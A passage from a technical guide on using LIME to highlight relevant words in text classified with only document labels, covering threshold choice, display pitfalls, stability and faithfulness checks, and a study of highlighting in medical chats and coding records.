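Tuning the threshold alone helped much less than letting the classifier decide whether to highlight a post. On HateXplain, tuning alone lowered F1 on toxic posts from 40.6 to 30.7, compared with 37.4 when the classifier decided. Some loss is unavoidable because toxic posts that the classifier misses get no highlights. The developer can choose the classifier's cut-off using only document labels.

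Some correctly labeled documents have no passage to mark. In the SemEval data, 6.1% of the toxic training comments and 19.7% of the toxic test comments had no marked passage, either because annotators disagreed or because no particular words made the comment toxic. Requiring a minimum raw weight as well as a minimum share may prevent some false highlights in such texts.

### Setting a threshold without marked passages

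Tuning a threshold on marked passages uses span annotations, even if the classifier was not trained on them. Pluciński and Klimczak describe the explanation-based approach as generally unsupervised, but they call choosing a threshold a "significant bottleneck" and tuned theirs on comments with marked words. Schouten and colleagues also tuned their LIME thresholds on marked text. *Learning to Explain* (2026) selects the top K words instead of using a threshold, but it sets K to the average number of words that people marked in the training data, which is 3, 9 or 15 depending on the dataset.

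Researchers who locate objects in images using only image labels face the same problem. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, call tuning on images with marked objects "implicit full supervision". They tuned an older method and five newer ones on the same marked images, and the newer ones brought no major improvement. A simple network trained directly on those images did better, with an average score of 72.3 against 64.5 for the older method. Each dataset had between 1,000 and 10,000 marked images, so the result doesn't show that a few dozen marked documents are enough to train a highlighter. A few dozen are often enough to choose a single threshold, provided the developer reports using them and tests on other documents.

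Without any marked passages, a developer can still set a threshold in several ways:

- **Limit the amount of colour.** The developer can compute weights for many unmarked documents and choose the threshold that highlights, say, 5% of all words. *ADAG* (2026) uses percentiles of the scores in a similar way to highlight examples for a language model to describe. Unlike top K, one threshold for the whole collection can leave some texts unmarked.
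- **Use documents from other classes.** Nothing in a billing question should count as urgent. The developer can raise the threshold until only a few such documents have any highlights. This requires only document labels, but it doesn't show how many useful words the threshold removes.
- **Query the classifier.** Chrysostomou and Aletras's method chooses a length for each text. It selects words that matter to the classifier, which may not be the words the reader wants.
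- **Use marks made by a program.** *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) found that thresholds based on machine-made boxes worked about as well as thresholds based on real ones. A language model could mark a sample of documents in the same way, although its choices would then influence the threshold.

Limiting how much text is highlighted is a sensible starting point, because the developer can adjust the limit after watching people read a few pages.

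### Displaying the highlights

The LIME package fades each word's colour according to its weight unless the developer turns this off. Graded colours can mislead. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that readers judge them relative to one another and not against a fixed scale. Longer words also get a larger area of colour, and word length influenced how important readers thought a word was. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the length effect and found that the words next to a coloured word also affect how important it looks.

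One uniform colour is usually better for someone who only wants to find the relevant passage. An auditor needs shading that varies with the weight, preferably on the same scale for every document. If the program gives the top word in each message full colour, a weight of 0.02 in one message looks as strong as a weight of 0.69 in another.

LIME can also draw its weights as a bar chart, but the labels may be unreadable in languages written from right to left. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, traced the fault to Matplotlib, the library that draws the chart. Version 3.10.8 puts the letters in the wrong order and fails to connect those that should join, but the weights are correct.

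To measure the damage, they drew 200 words per language as chart labels, read them back with text-recognition software and counted the character errors. The error rate is 0 when the software recovers every character and near 1 when it recovers almost none. The table also covers a common workaround, which reshapes and reorders the letters before passing them to Matplotlib.

| Language | Default, 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 |
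|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The workaround never helped with Urdu, because it substitutes character codes that the Urdu font in the test doesn't contain. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixes the default but breaks the workaround by reordering letters that are already in display order. A developer who upgrades without removing the workaround gets unreadable labels and no error message. The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew mostly come from the limits of the recognition software.

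Zia and Malik's own package, SHAP-RTL, gave the same low error rates with both versions. However, it draws labels as images, so screen readers can't read them, and its charts still run from left to right. A highlighter that colours the original text on a web page avoids this fault, because the browser draws the text without Matplotlib.

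## Checking that the highlights are stable and true to the classifier

Without marked passages, a developer can't measure whether LIME found the words a reader wants. The developer can still check whether the highlights reflect the classifier or are artifacts of LIME, using only the classifier and some documents.

### Repeating the run

To see how much the random sampling affects the highlights, the developer can run LIME several times with different seeds and compare the highlighted words. The LIME package's random_state option sets the seed. Using the same seed every time makes the highlights reproducible, but it hides the variation without reducing it.

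A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of words highlighted in both runs divided by the number highlighted in either. If two runs each highlight five words and share four, the index is 4/6, or 0.67. The rank correlation that Telnoff and colleagues used for document images counts every unit, but in a long text most words have weights near zero and their order is largely random. Overlap is therefore more relevant to a highlighter.

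*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) measured this noise on three kinds of text. It compared explanations built from 1,000 to 7,000 perturbed texts with one built from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% for social-media posts of about 11 words and 84% for descriptions of symptoms of about 29 words, but only 71.5% for film reviews of about 230 words. For the reviews, small changes in the number of perturbed texts made a large difference when there were fewer than about 4,000.

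The noise comes from the surrogate's errors. If a classifier simply added up a fixed effect for each word, LIME's linear formula would fit every perturbed text and each run would give practically the same weights. Otherwise, the weights depend on which texts LIME happens to draw. For a long text and the default kernel, a rough calculation gives

standard deviation of a weight ≈ 2.9 × E / √n

where E is the surrogate's typical error and n is the number of samples. The formula also works for the short message "chest pain since Monday", where E is about 0.07. With 5,000 samples, the weight of "pain" varies by about 0.003 around 0.692, which could never change the ranking.

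In a long letter, the weights are much closer together. Suppose E is 0.10, so each weight has a standard deviation of 0.004, and two words have true weights of 0.012 and 0.010. LIME will put them in the wrong order in about a third of runs.

### How many samples are enough

The convergence theorem of Mardaoui and Garreau gives a number of samples that is guaranteed to be enough. Let w be the list of fixed values that the weights approach, and ŵ the list from one run. For any error ε and any probability of failure η, the distance between the two lists is less than ε with probability at least 1 − η if

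n ≥ constant × max{M² d⁹ e^(10/v²), M d⁵ e^(5/v²)} × ln(8d/η) / ε²

Here d is the number of distinct words, v is the kernel width and M is an upper limit on the classifier's output (1 if the output is a probability). The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the weights.

The required number of samples is far too large to use. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so twice as many distinct words require more than 500 times as many samples. It also includes the factor e^(10/v²), which is about 3 × 10⁶⁹ at the default kernel width v of 0.25. For 100 distinct words, an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 10⁹¹ samples, before multiplying by the constant. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and 5,000 samples worked well in the paper's experiments on short documents.

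A more practical rule starts from the noise itself. The developer runs LIME five times with 5,000 samples and averages each word's weight. Let s be the typical standard deviation of a weight between runs, and g the gap between the lowest highlighted word and the highest unhighlighted one. For the gap to be twice as large as the noise in it, the number of samples should be about

new n = 8 × n × (s/g)²

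If s is 0.004 and the gap g is 0.02, 1,600 samples are enough. If g is 0.004, it takes 40,000. For smaller gaps, it makes more sense to treat the two words as tied and highlight both or neither. The five runs are still useful because their average is about as precise as a single run with 25,000 samples.

Short texts often need fewer samples than the default. Burger and colleagues looked at how quickly the explanations settled, then used 1,500 samples for the posts, 2,500 for the symptoms and 4,500 for the film reviews. Because of the computing time, they did not explore numbers far above 5,000, so their results don't show how much a long document would gain from 40,000.

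Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a stricter test, which counts how many of the top features have a reliable order. They run the method 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's weight. An explanation is k-stable if the distributions of any two of its top k features overlap by less than a chosen amount. They tried the test on tables of numbers, not text, and found that the less important features tended to overlap more. A highlighter that shades words by weight could show at most k shades. If it uses only one colour, the order of the highlighted words doesn't matter, so 50 runs are hard to justify.

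### Changing the kernel width

The kernel width still affects the explanation when more samples are used. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the weight of the word "came" in one explanation was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

An invented classifier for complaints shows how a sign can change. "Refund" raises the probability by 0.20 in most messages but lowers it by 0.10 if the message also contains "thanks", as in "thanks for the refund". In a long message with both words, "refund" gets these weights:

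| Kernel width v | Setting in the package | Weight of "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | 25 | +0.01 |
| very large | very large | +0.05 |

With a narrow kernel, the texts that get the most weight still contain "thanks", so "refund" looks like evidence against a complaint. With a wide kernel, "thanks" is missing from half of them. Neither result is wrong, because each kernel averages the effect of "refund" over a different mix of texts. Deleting only "refund" from the original message would raise the probability of a complaint by 0.10, and the narrow kernel gives the closest estimate of that change.

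A narrow kernel gives most perturbed texts almost no influence, so LIME needs more samples for the same precision. At a width of 0.10, it needs almost three times as many, assuming the surrogate's errors stay the same size.

Testing several kernel widths requires no extra queries. The width affects only how much each perturbed text counts, so the developer can save the classifier's scores and refit the surrogate for each width. The LIME package's lower-level function explain_instance_with_data accepts saved scores. Reusing the same samples also means that any difference comes from the kernel, not chance. Half and double the default are reasonable widths to try. If a highlighted word's weight changes sign between them, the developer can delete the word from the complete text and see how the classifier's score changes.

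### Reading R-squared

The package calculates R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces, as follows:

R² = 1 − [sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²] / [sum of π(z) × (f(z) − average f)²]

As before, f is the classifier, g is the surrogate and π is the sample weight. The average is also weighted. An R² of 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average.

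The table gives approximate values for some simple rules in a long text with the default kernel. Each classifier returns 1 if the rule holds and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Weight of each word in the rule | R² |
|---|---|---|
| contains one given word | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| contains both of two words | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| contains all of three words | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| contains exactly one of two words | −0.26 | 0.17 |

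LIME still ranks the three right words first when R² is 0.69, so that value is no reason to discard the highlights. The low R² in the last row, however, is a warning. If a text contains both words, deleting either one raises the output from 0 to 1, but the weights imply a change of only 0.26.

A low R² can also mean that the explanation has too few words. If a classifier uses 40 words about equally and LIME keeps ten, most of the variation remains unexplained, even though the ten words matter. The developer can check for this by refitting with all the words. If R² stays low, the classifier probably depends on combinations of words or responds erratically to text with words missing. More samples won't help with either problem. R² may even fall slightly as the number of samples grows, because a formula with many words can fit a small sample partly by chance.

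There is no universal cut-off for R². When the classifier's score barely changes, as with a billing question that always gets about 0.02 for "urgent", R² can be low because there is little variation to explain. Comparing R² across similar documents and reading those with the lowest values is more useful than applying a fixed cut-off. Even when R² is high, the surrogate's prediction for the original text can be far from the classifier's score, so the developer should also compare the two. The package reports the surrogate's prediction.

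### Deleting the highlights, then keeping only them

R² shows how well the surrogate fits, but the reader sees only the highlights. Two measures from DeYoung and colleagues test those directly. Let f(x) be the classifier's probability for the predicted class:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the highlighted words alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high because deleting the words that matter lowers the score, and sufficiency should be low because those words alone should nearly reproduce the original score. The table applies both measures to "chest pain since Monday", to which the classifier assigns a 0.90 probability of "urgent".

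| Highlighted words | Score without them | Score with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| chest | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| chest pain | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| since Monday | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| the whole message | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

"Pain" does as well as "chest pain" on comprehensiveness, and only the sufficiency score shows that "chest" is missing. On both measures, highlighting the whole message (last row) scores as well as highlighting the right two words, so comparisons are fair only between highlights of the same length.

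To compare methods without choosing a single highlight length, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The table gives comprehensiveness for LIME, for two methods that use the network's internals (gradients and attention), and for random scores.

| Dataset | Average tokens | LIME | Gradients | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 16 | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.081 |
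| Fact checking | 327 | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 3,583 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Clinical trials | 4,761 | 0.006 | 0.046 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

LIME did best on the shorter texts, often by a wide margin, but hardly better than chance on the clinical-trial articles. Length may not be the only reason. The simpler network used for the two datasets with the longest texts classified badly, with F1 scores below 0.5, and a poor classifier may have learned little that LIME could highlight. Even so, LIME's results on film reviews may not carry over to documents of several thousand words.

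### The objection to deletion tests

Like LIME's samples, these tests give the classifier text with words removed, so part of any drop in the score may come from the text being broken rather than from the loss of important words.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how far this can distort the results. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text left after removing them. Their system sends complete texts to the original classifier, but returns full confidence in the predicted class for highlighted words alone and zero confidence for leftover text. If the classifier gives a review 0.7 and its leftover text 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The system raises it to 0.7 by returning 0 for the leftover text.

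On film reviews, this raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.38 to 0.82 without changing the classifier's prediction on any complete review. It also raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's original score.

The trick requires control over the classifier, so it is mainly a reason to distrust leaderboards. A developer testing an ordinary classifier has no motive to cheat, and the original scores of 0.38 for LIME and 0.01 for random highlights still suggest that LIME found words that mattered to the classifier. Deleting the same number of random words is essential because it shows how much of the drop comes from damaging the text.

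Random deletion is an imperfect control because it mostly removes common words such as "the". Deleting random words that are about as rare as the highlighted ones makes the comparison fairer. The test also favours LIME over gradient-based methods, because LIME also uses deletion to choose its words. Repeating the test with plausible substitutes instead of deletions reduces this advantage.

### A test on clinical notes

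In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) applied LIME to much messier text. They had 467 hospital discharge summaries for patients with kidney stones and trained a version of the language model ModernBERT to predict whether a stay was longer than the median. For 20 test summaries, they removed LIME's top ten tokens one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, and recorded the probability of the predicted class.

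Removing the top one or two tokens in LIME's ranking typically caused a sharp drop, but deletions after the first three or four made little difference. Removing random tokens had a weaker and more gradual effect. The comparison supports LIME's first few choices, and Miok and colleagues conclude that the lower-ranked tokens contribute little.

A flat deletion curve is not enough to conclude that the remaining words are unimportant, because the score may already have fallen as far as it can. In "chest pain since Monday", deleting "chest" doesn't change the score once "pain" is gone, although "chest" matters while "pain" is present. Deleting each lower-ranked word separately from the complete text would distinguish unimportant words from words like "chest".

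The researchers also pooled the top ten tokens from each of 20 summaries. The most frequent included underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After the researchers filtered these out, medical terms such as "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" dominated the list.

Miok and colleagues attribute this to token-level explanation, but there are other possible causes. LIME by default deletes every occurrence of a word together, and removing every "and" from a long note damages it far more than removing a single "cystoscopy". The classifier may also use formatting, because notes about long stays could follow a different template. With only 467 summaries, it could easily have learned such a pattern. Filtering out stopwords hides the problem whatever its cause, and can hide a meaningful "no". A better first step is to remove the suspicious tokens from the complete text,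 one occurrence at a time, and see whether the classifier's score changes.

In a third test, they wrote an artificial note about a patient with chest pain and had LIME produce 500 versions with words removed. Of these, 86 scored above 0.75 for a long stay, including one with little grammar left. The researchers treat this as evidence of a fundamental flaw, but the evidence is weak because the classifier was trained only on notes about patients with kidney stones, so even the complete note was unlike its training data. A high score for a fragment also isn't necessarily an error if the words that matter are still there.

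### Small changes of wording

Readers expect two messages that say the same thing to have similar highlights. Burger and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a program that searches for rewordings that change the highlights. It leaves stopwords and LIME's top words alone and replaces other words with near-synonyms, as long as the predicted class stays the same. It may change about a tenth of the words, or three in a short text, and it keeps the replacements that alter the explanation most. In one message about a rash and joint pain, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking.

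The table shows, for a BERT classifier, the average share of LIME's top words that stayed at the top. The first results column comes from rerunning LIME on unchanged text.

| Text | Words compared | Same text again | Random rewording | Harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | top 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Symptoms | top 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Social-media posts | top 2 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

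Much of the instability appears even when the text is unchanged. On film reviews, running LIME again on the same text replaces nearly one of the top five words on average, and random rewording adds little to that. Rewording chosen to disrupt the highlights replaces more of the top words, but part of that increase may be noise, because the program runs LIME on many reworded versions and keeps those whose highlights change most.

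How unstable LIME appears also depends on how similarity is measured. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a message about heartburn. The similarity of the two explanations was 0.72 by the Jaccard index but only 0.10 by a version of Kendall's tau that counts the positions where the lists differ. Both measures treat "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated. In the symptom data, the researchers tried to push similarity below 50% and succeeded in 98% of cases by the Jaccard index. When they gave partial credit for synonyms, the success rate fell to 8%.

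Their preferred measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the top word, then the top two, and so on:

RBO = (1 − p) × sum over r of p^(r−1) × (share of the top r words that both lists contain)

A smaller p makes RBO give more weight to the first few ranks. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) used RBO to look for the fewest changes that alter an explanation. With p = 0.5, changing one "really" to "truly" lowered the similarity to 49%. Swapping the top two words is enough to lower RBO from 1 to about 0.5 at that setting, so the 49% may reflect only a small change in ranking. If the program colours the top five words in one shade, such a swap changes nothing on the page. A stability check for highlights should therefore compare the highlighted words themselves and match each replaced word with its substitute.

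Careless edits change the highlights more than synonyms do. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested typing errors, deleted words, reordered words and paraphrased sentences. In a subset of 180 cases with BERT and short film reviews, LIME's top word changed in 74% of cases, and the top five words before and after the edit had an average Jaccard index of 0.51. The top word also changed in 59% of the same cases with a method that deletes one word at a time and so has no sampling noise. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from how BERT responds to the edits, and taking more LIME samples can't remove that part.

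Zhang and colleagues also used the one-word method to compare classifiers and types of edit. The top word changed in 47% of cases for BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, but in only 12.5% for larger language models such as Llama. For BERT and RoBERTa, deleting words changed the top word in 83% of cases, sometimes unavoidably because the edit can remove that word. Synonyms and paraphrases changed it in about 3%. If ordinary typing errors change the highlights, a different classifier may help more than a different explanation method.

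### A checking procedure

About 50 documents are enough for a first check if they include some long ones and some that are hard to classify. Running LIME five times on each document, with 5,000 samples per run, takes 1.25 million queries, or about 42 minutes for a classifier that processes 500 texts a second. Sampling noise is the first thing to check because it affects every later comparison.

1. **Repeat each explanation five times with different seeds.** Compare the highlighted words, raise the number of samples where the gap at the cut-off is too small, and average the runs.
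2. **Compare the surrogate with the classifier.** Read the documents with the lowest R² and those where the surrogate's prediction for the original text is furthest from the classifier's score. Refit with all the words before blaming the classifier.
3. **Refit the saved samples with half and double the kernel width.** Delete any highlighted word that changes sign from the complete text, and trust that result for the text as written.
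4. **Delete the highlights, then keep only them.** Compare both scores with the average for at least 20 random selections of the same number of words. If the highlights do no better, don't show them.
5. **List the most frequent highlighted words in the whole sample.** Stopwords, numbers and formatting marks near the top call for individual deletions and perhaps for cleaner training data.
6. **Replace a few unhighlighted words with synonyms and add some typing errors.** Compare the change in the highlights with the change between repeat runs in step 1, since only the excess comes from the new wording.

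## A test on medical messages

For their 2021 study, Ozyegen, Kabe and Cevik had a large set of patients' chats with document labels and a smaller set in which people had marked the words worth highlighting, so they could measure how much performance a label-only method loses.

### The data and the five methods

The chats came from an online service where patients write to doctors. The researchers had 33,699 conversations, each with an issue category from the patient's questionnaire, and kept six of the eight categories. They trained two classifiers to predict the category: logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. Both used the TF-IDF scores of single words, pairs and triples. The researchers then ran LIME on each test message and highlighted the words with a weight above 0.005.

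The test compared LIME with plain TF-IDF scores, which need no labels, and with two LSTM neural networks trained to highlight. Both networks first learned to tell medical terms from ordinary words, using a vocabulary of more than 660,000 medical terms, and then learned from the marked chats. The one-word network processes a single word at a time, while the full-message network processes the whole message.

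The researchers tested all five methods on patients' messages from marked chats and on 100 transcribed medical reports from MTSamples, a public collection. Three annotators marked each text. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.82 on the chats and 0.85 on the transcripts. None of the methods was trained on the transcripts.

### Results

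These are the results on the chats, with thresholds of 0.01 for TF-IDF, 0.005 for LIME and 0.5 for the networks:

| Method | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-message network | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| One-word network | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| TF-IDF | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| LIME with logistic regression | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| LIME with SVM | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

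And these are the results on the transcripts, with the same thresholds:

| Method | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-message network | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| One-word network | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| LIME with logistic regression | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| LIME with SVM | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| TF-IDF | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

On the chats, LIME with either classifier did worse than TF-IDF, so using the category labels did not help. The annotators had marked only about three in ten of the words LIME highlighted. The networks trained on marked chats did far better on both sets.

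### Why LIME missed what doctors wanted

In the individual messages the researchers examined, LIME and TF-IDF missed dates and numbers, which doctors consider important. The full-message network found patients' gender and age as well as symptoms and drugs. Dates and ages, like "Tuesday" in the clinic's messages, barely help a classifier distinguish categories.

The layout of the chats may also have helped the trained networks. Both conversations printed in the paper open with the same series of statements, giving the patient's name, gender, age, main issue and medications. A network can easily learn to highlight whatever follows "Age is". The layout can't be the main reason for the lead, though, because the full-message network also reached 0.92 on the transcripts.

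The one-word network reached a PR-AUC of 0.86 even though it gives a word the same score wherever it occurs. Most of the gap between LIME and the best method can therefore be closed without using context. LIME ranked the words badly because its classifiers could predict the categories largely without the words doctors wanted highlighted.

This suggests that adding a medical vocabulary and a few patterns for dates, ages and doses would be an easy way to improve the highlighter. The researchers had the vocabulary but didn't report testing whether simply looking words up in it would work. The closest comparison is with the networks before they had seen any marked chats, when they did much worse than after training.

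### Why the transcripts look better for LIME

With logistic regression, LIME's PR-AUC was 0.36 on the chats and 0.58 on the transcripts. Ozyegen and colleagues consider the transcripts a fairer test because almost all the marked words in them are medical terms. They conclude that LIME captures these terms better than TF-IDF does.

However, LIME's ROC-AUC hardly changed (from 0.70 to 0.72). Unlike PR-AUC, ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the share of marked words. A rough calculation from the precision, recall and ROC-AUC suggests that annotators marked about 15% of the words in the chats and a third of those in the transcripts. A random ranking's PR-AUC would roughly equal these shares, so most of LIME's apparent improvement comes from the larger share of marked words in the transcripts.

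TF-IDF changed much more: its ROC-AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The researchers had computed its word scores from the chats, and a word that never occurs there normally gets no score. Patients seldom write "postnasal", for example, which appears in one of the transcripts. Such gaps would explain why TF-IDF highlighted so few of the marked words in the transcripts (recall of 0.05), although most of the words it highlighted were right.

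TF-IDF needs no labels, so the researchers could have recomputed it on the over 2,300 transcripts in MTSamples. They didn't, so the second table is weak evidence that LIME beats TF-IDF. It does suggest that a classifier trained on many chats works better on a new kind of text than TF-IDF scores from a small set of chats.

The hand-picked thresholds are another weakness. Ozyegen and colleagues sometimes chose them to give two methods similar precision or recall, so the precision and recall columns partly reflect those choices. The ranking of the five methods by PR-AUC or ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the thresholds, and it is the same for both measures on each set.

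### The better classifier gave worse highlights

The SVM predicted every issue category with a higher F1 than logistic regression, but its highlights were worse on both test sets, by 0.07 in PR-AUC on the chats and 0.05 on the transcripts. The paper doesn't explain why. The SVM may have relied more heavily on a few distinctive words and ranked other medical terms lower. The differences are modest and come from a single pair of classifiers, so they don't show that SVMs are bad for highlighting.

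The researchers also trained an LSTM to predict the category, but left its LIME results out of the tables. They found that it spread its weight over more words than the other two classifiers did, and they say this made the highlights significantly worse. Spreading the weight doesn't necessarily lower PR-AUC, which depends only on how the words are ranked. The LSTM may have ranked the words badly, or its weights may have been so close together that LIME's sampling noise changed their order. Without its scores, readers can't tell whether a different threshold would have solved the problem.

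Other neural classifiers can do the opposite. The one that Miok and colleagues trained on hospital notes relied mainly on a few tokens. A developer should therefore check how a particular classifier distributes its weights before ruling out neural networks.

Leaving out the LSTM also limits the published results to classifiers for which LIME is least useful. Logistic regression and an SVM with a linear kernel are both linear, so the researchers could have multiplied each coefficient by its TF-IDF score instead of running LIME. That would also have shown which phrases mattered, because these classifiers can have a separate coefficient for "chest pain", while LIME has to divide the phrase's effect between "chest" and "pain".

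### What clinicians thought of LIME's highlights

Ozyegen and colleagues didn't test whether highlights help doctors answer faster or better, and they list such a trial as future work. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) offers some evidence about doctors' opinions. Clinicians were shown hospital admission notes with LIME highlights explaining a classifier's prediction of the patient's outcome. Fourteen participants said the highlighted words matched their own thinking, and one singled out "intubated" and "unresponsive" as good choices.

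Others were bothered by highlights on words such as "of" and "with", or on parts of the note that they considered irrelevant. Some wanted new passages highlighted instead of repetitions of the same word. LIME tends to highlight repetitions because its default setting gives every occurrence of a word the same weight. Explanations written in sentences got the most positive feedback. These are opinions about explanations of a prediction, so they don't show how much time a highlighter would save a doctor reading a patient's message.

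### Later results from medical coding

More recent medical studies suggest that document labels can produce much better highlights when the label matches what the reader is looking for. Most of these studies concern medical coding, in which staff assign standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to a patient's record. A reviewer checking a code wants to see the words that justify it, so the label closely matches the reviewer's purpose.

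In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on about 48,000 hospital discharge summaries, each labelled with codes for the whole document. For 181 of these summaries, professional coders had also marked the evidence for each code. The researchers used those marks to train one version of the classifier and trained the others with only the codes.

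Their best label-only method combines token masking with an explanation method called AttInGrad. Token masking hides about 90% of a text and trains the classifier to make the same predictions from the rest, which discourages it from using irrelevant words. AttInGrad then multiplies each token's attention weight by a measure based on how sensitive the prediction is to that token. Attention often falls on punctuation and formatting marks, and multiplying by the second measure reduces this problem. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

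| Classifier trained on | Explanation method | F1 | PR-AUC | Codes with nothing highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | Attention | 0.366 | 0.314 | 21.1% |
| Codes and marked evidence | Attention | 0.422 | 0.373 | 13.5% |
| Codes only, with token masking | AttInGrad | 0.419 | 0.378 | 2.8% |
| Codes and marked evidence | AttInGrad | 0.430 | 0.388 | 1.2% |

The label-only method matched the earlier method that used marked evidence. When both classifiers used AttInGrad, the one that used marked evidence scored slightly higher, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. A PR-AUC of 0.378 is much better than a comparison with the telehealth scores suggests, because the evidence for a code is often about two words in a document of around 2,000. A random ranking would score close to 0.001.

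This result doesn't contradict the telehealth study. Edin and colleagues used the marks only to guide the classifier's attention, while Ozyegen and colleagues trained a network to highlight the marked words. The coders had also marked evidence for the same codes that the classifier predicted, whereas the telehealth annotators marked what a doctor would want to read and the classifier predicted something else.

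In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) re-examined these classifiers and pointed out that even the label-only method used marked evidence to set its highlighting threshold. This affects F1 but not PR-AUC. They also found that the classifier trained with marks more often highlighted exactly the right words and less often missed them completely. They recommend paying for marked evidence if exact matches are important, and say the expense may be unnecessary otherwise.

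They also noticed that the classifiers sometimes highlighted a drug along with the condition it treats, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". A coder may reject the drug as evidence for a diagnosis, but a doctor answering the patient would probably want to see it.

These improvements come from AttInGrad, not LIME. Edin and colleagues found AttInGrad more plausible than every other method they compared, including LIME. Beckh and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable for medical coding because it takes too much computation. But AttInGrad requires access to the network's internals, so developers can't use it on a classifier they can only query.

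Training on document codes alone doesn't guarantee good highlights either. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2026), Li, Schlegel and colleagues had medical professionals mark 150 discharge summaries more thoroughly than earlier annotators had. Three classifiers trained only on codes, with highlights taken from their attention weights, reached an F1 between 0.065 and 0.088 in a comparison of highlighted words that ignored their position. The language model Gemini 2-Flash, which was given the code and had to find the supporting passages, reached 0.373. The classifiers highlighted a fixed 200 tokens, and Li and colleagues tested only their attention weights, so the result doesn't show how well AttInGrad would have done on these summaries.

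### How many marked chats beat the free method

Ozyegen and colleagues also measured how the trained networks improved with more data. Each time, they took the networks that had learned only the medical vocabulary and trained them on a random selection of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 300 marked chats. PR-AUC rose with the number of chats. The full-message network was better than the one-word network at every size except zero, when neither had seen a marked chat.

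The researchers don't say at what point the networks overtook LIME's 0.36 or TF-IDF's 0.40, but a few hundred marked chats were clearly enough, since the networks' final scores were 0.86 and 0.92. If marking a chat takes three minutes, one person can mark 300 in 15 hours. That is little work for a service that handles tens of thousands of conversations, especially since it needs some marked chats anyway to test the method that doesn't train on them.

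With current language models, even fewer marks may be useful. Li and colleagues added examples from five marked documents per code to Gemini's instructions and tested it on the remaining documents. F1 rose from 0.322 to 0.664 for high blood pressure and from 0.433 to 0.548 for long-term use of blood thinners. Both codes are among the five most common in the data, so results may differ for rarer codes.

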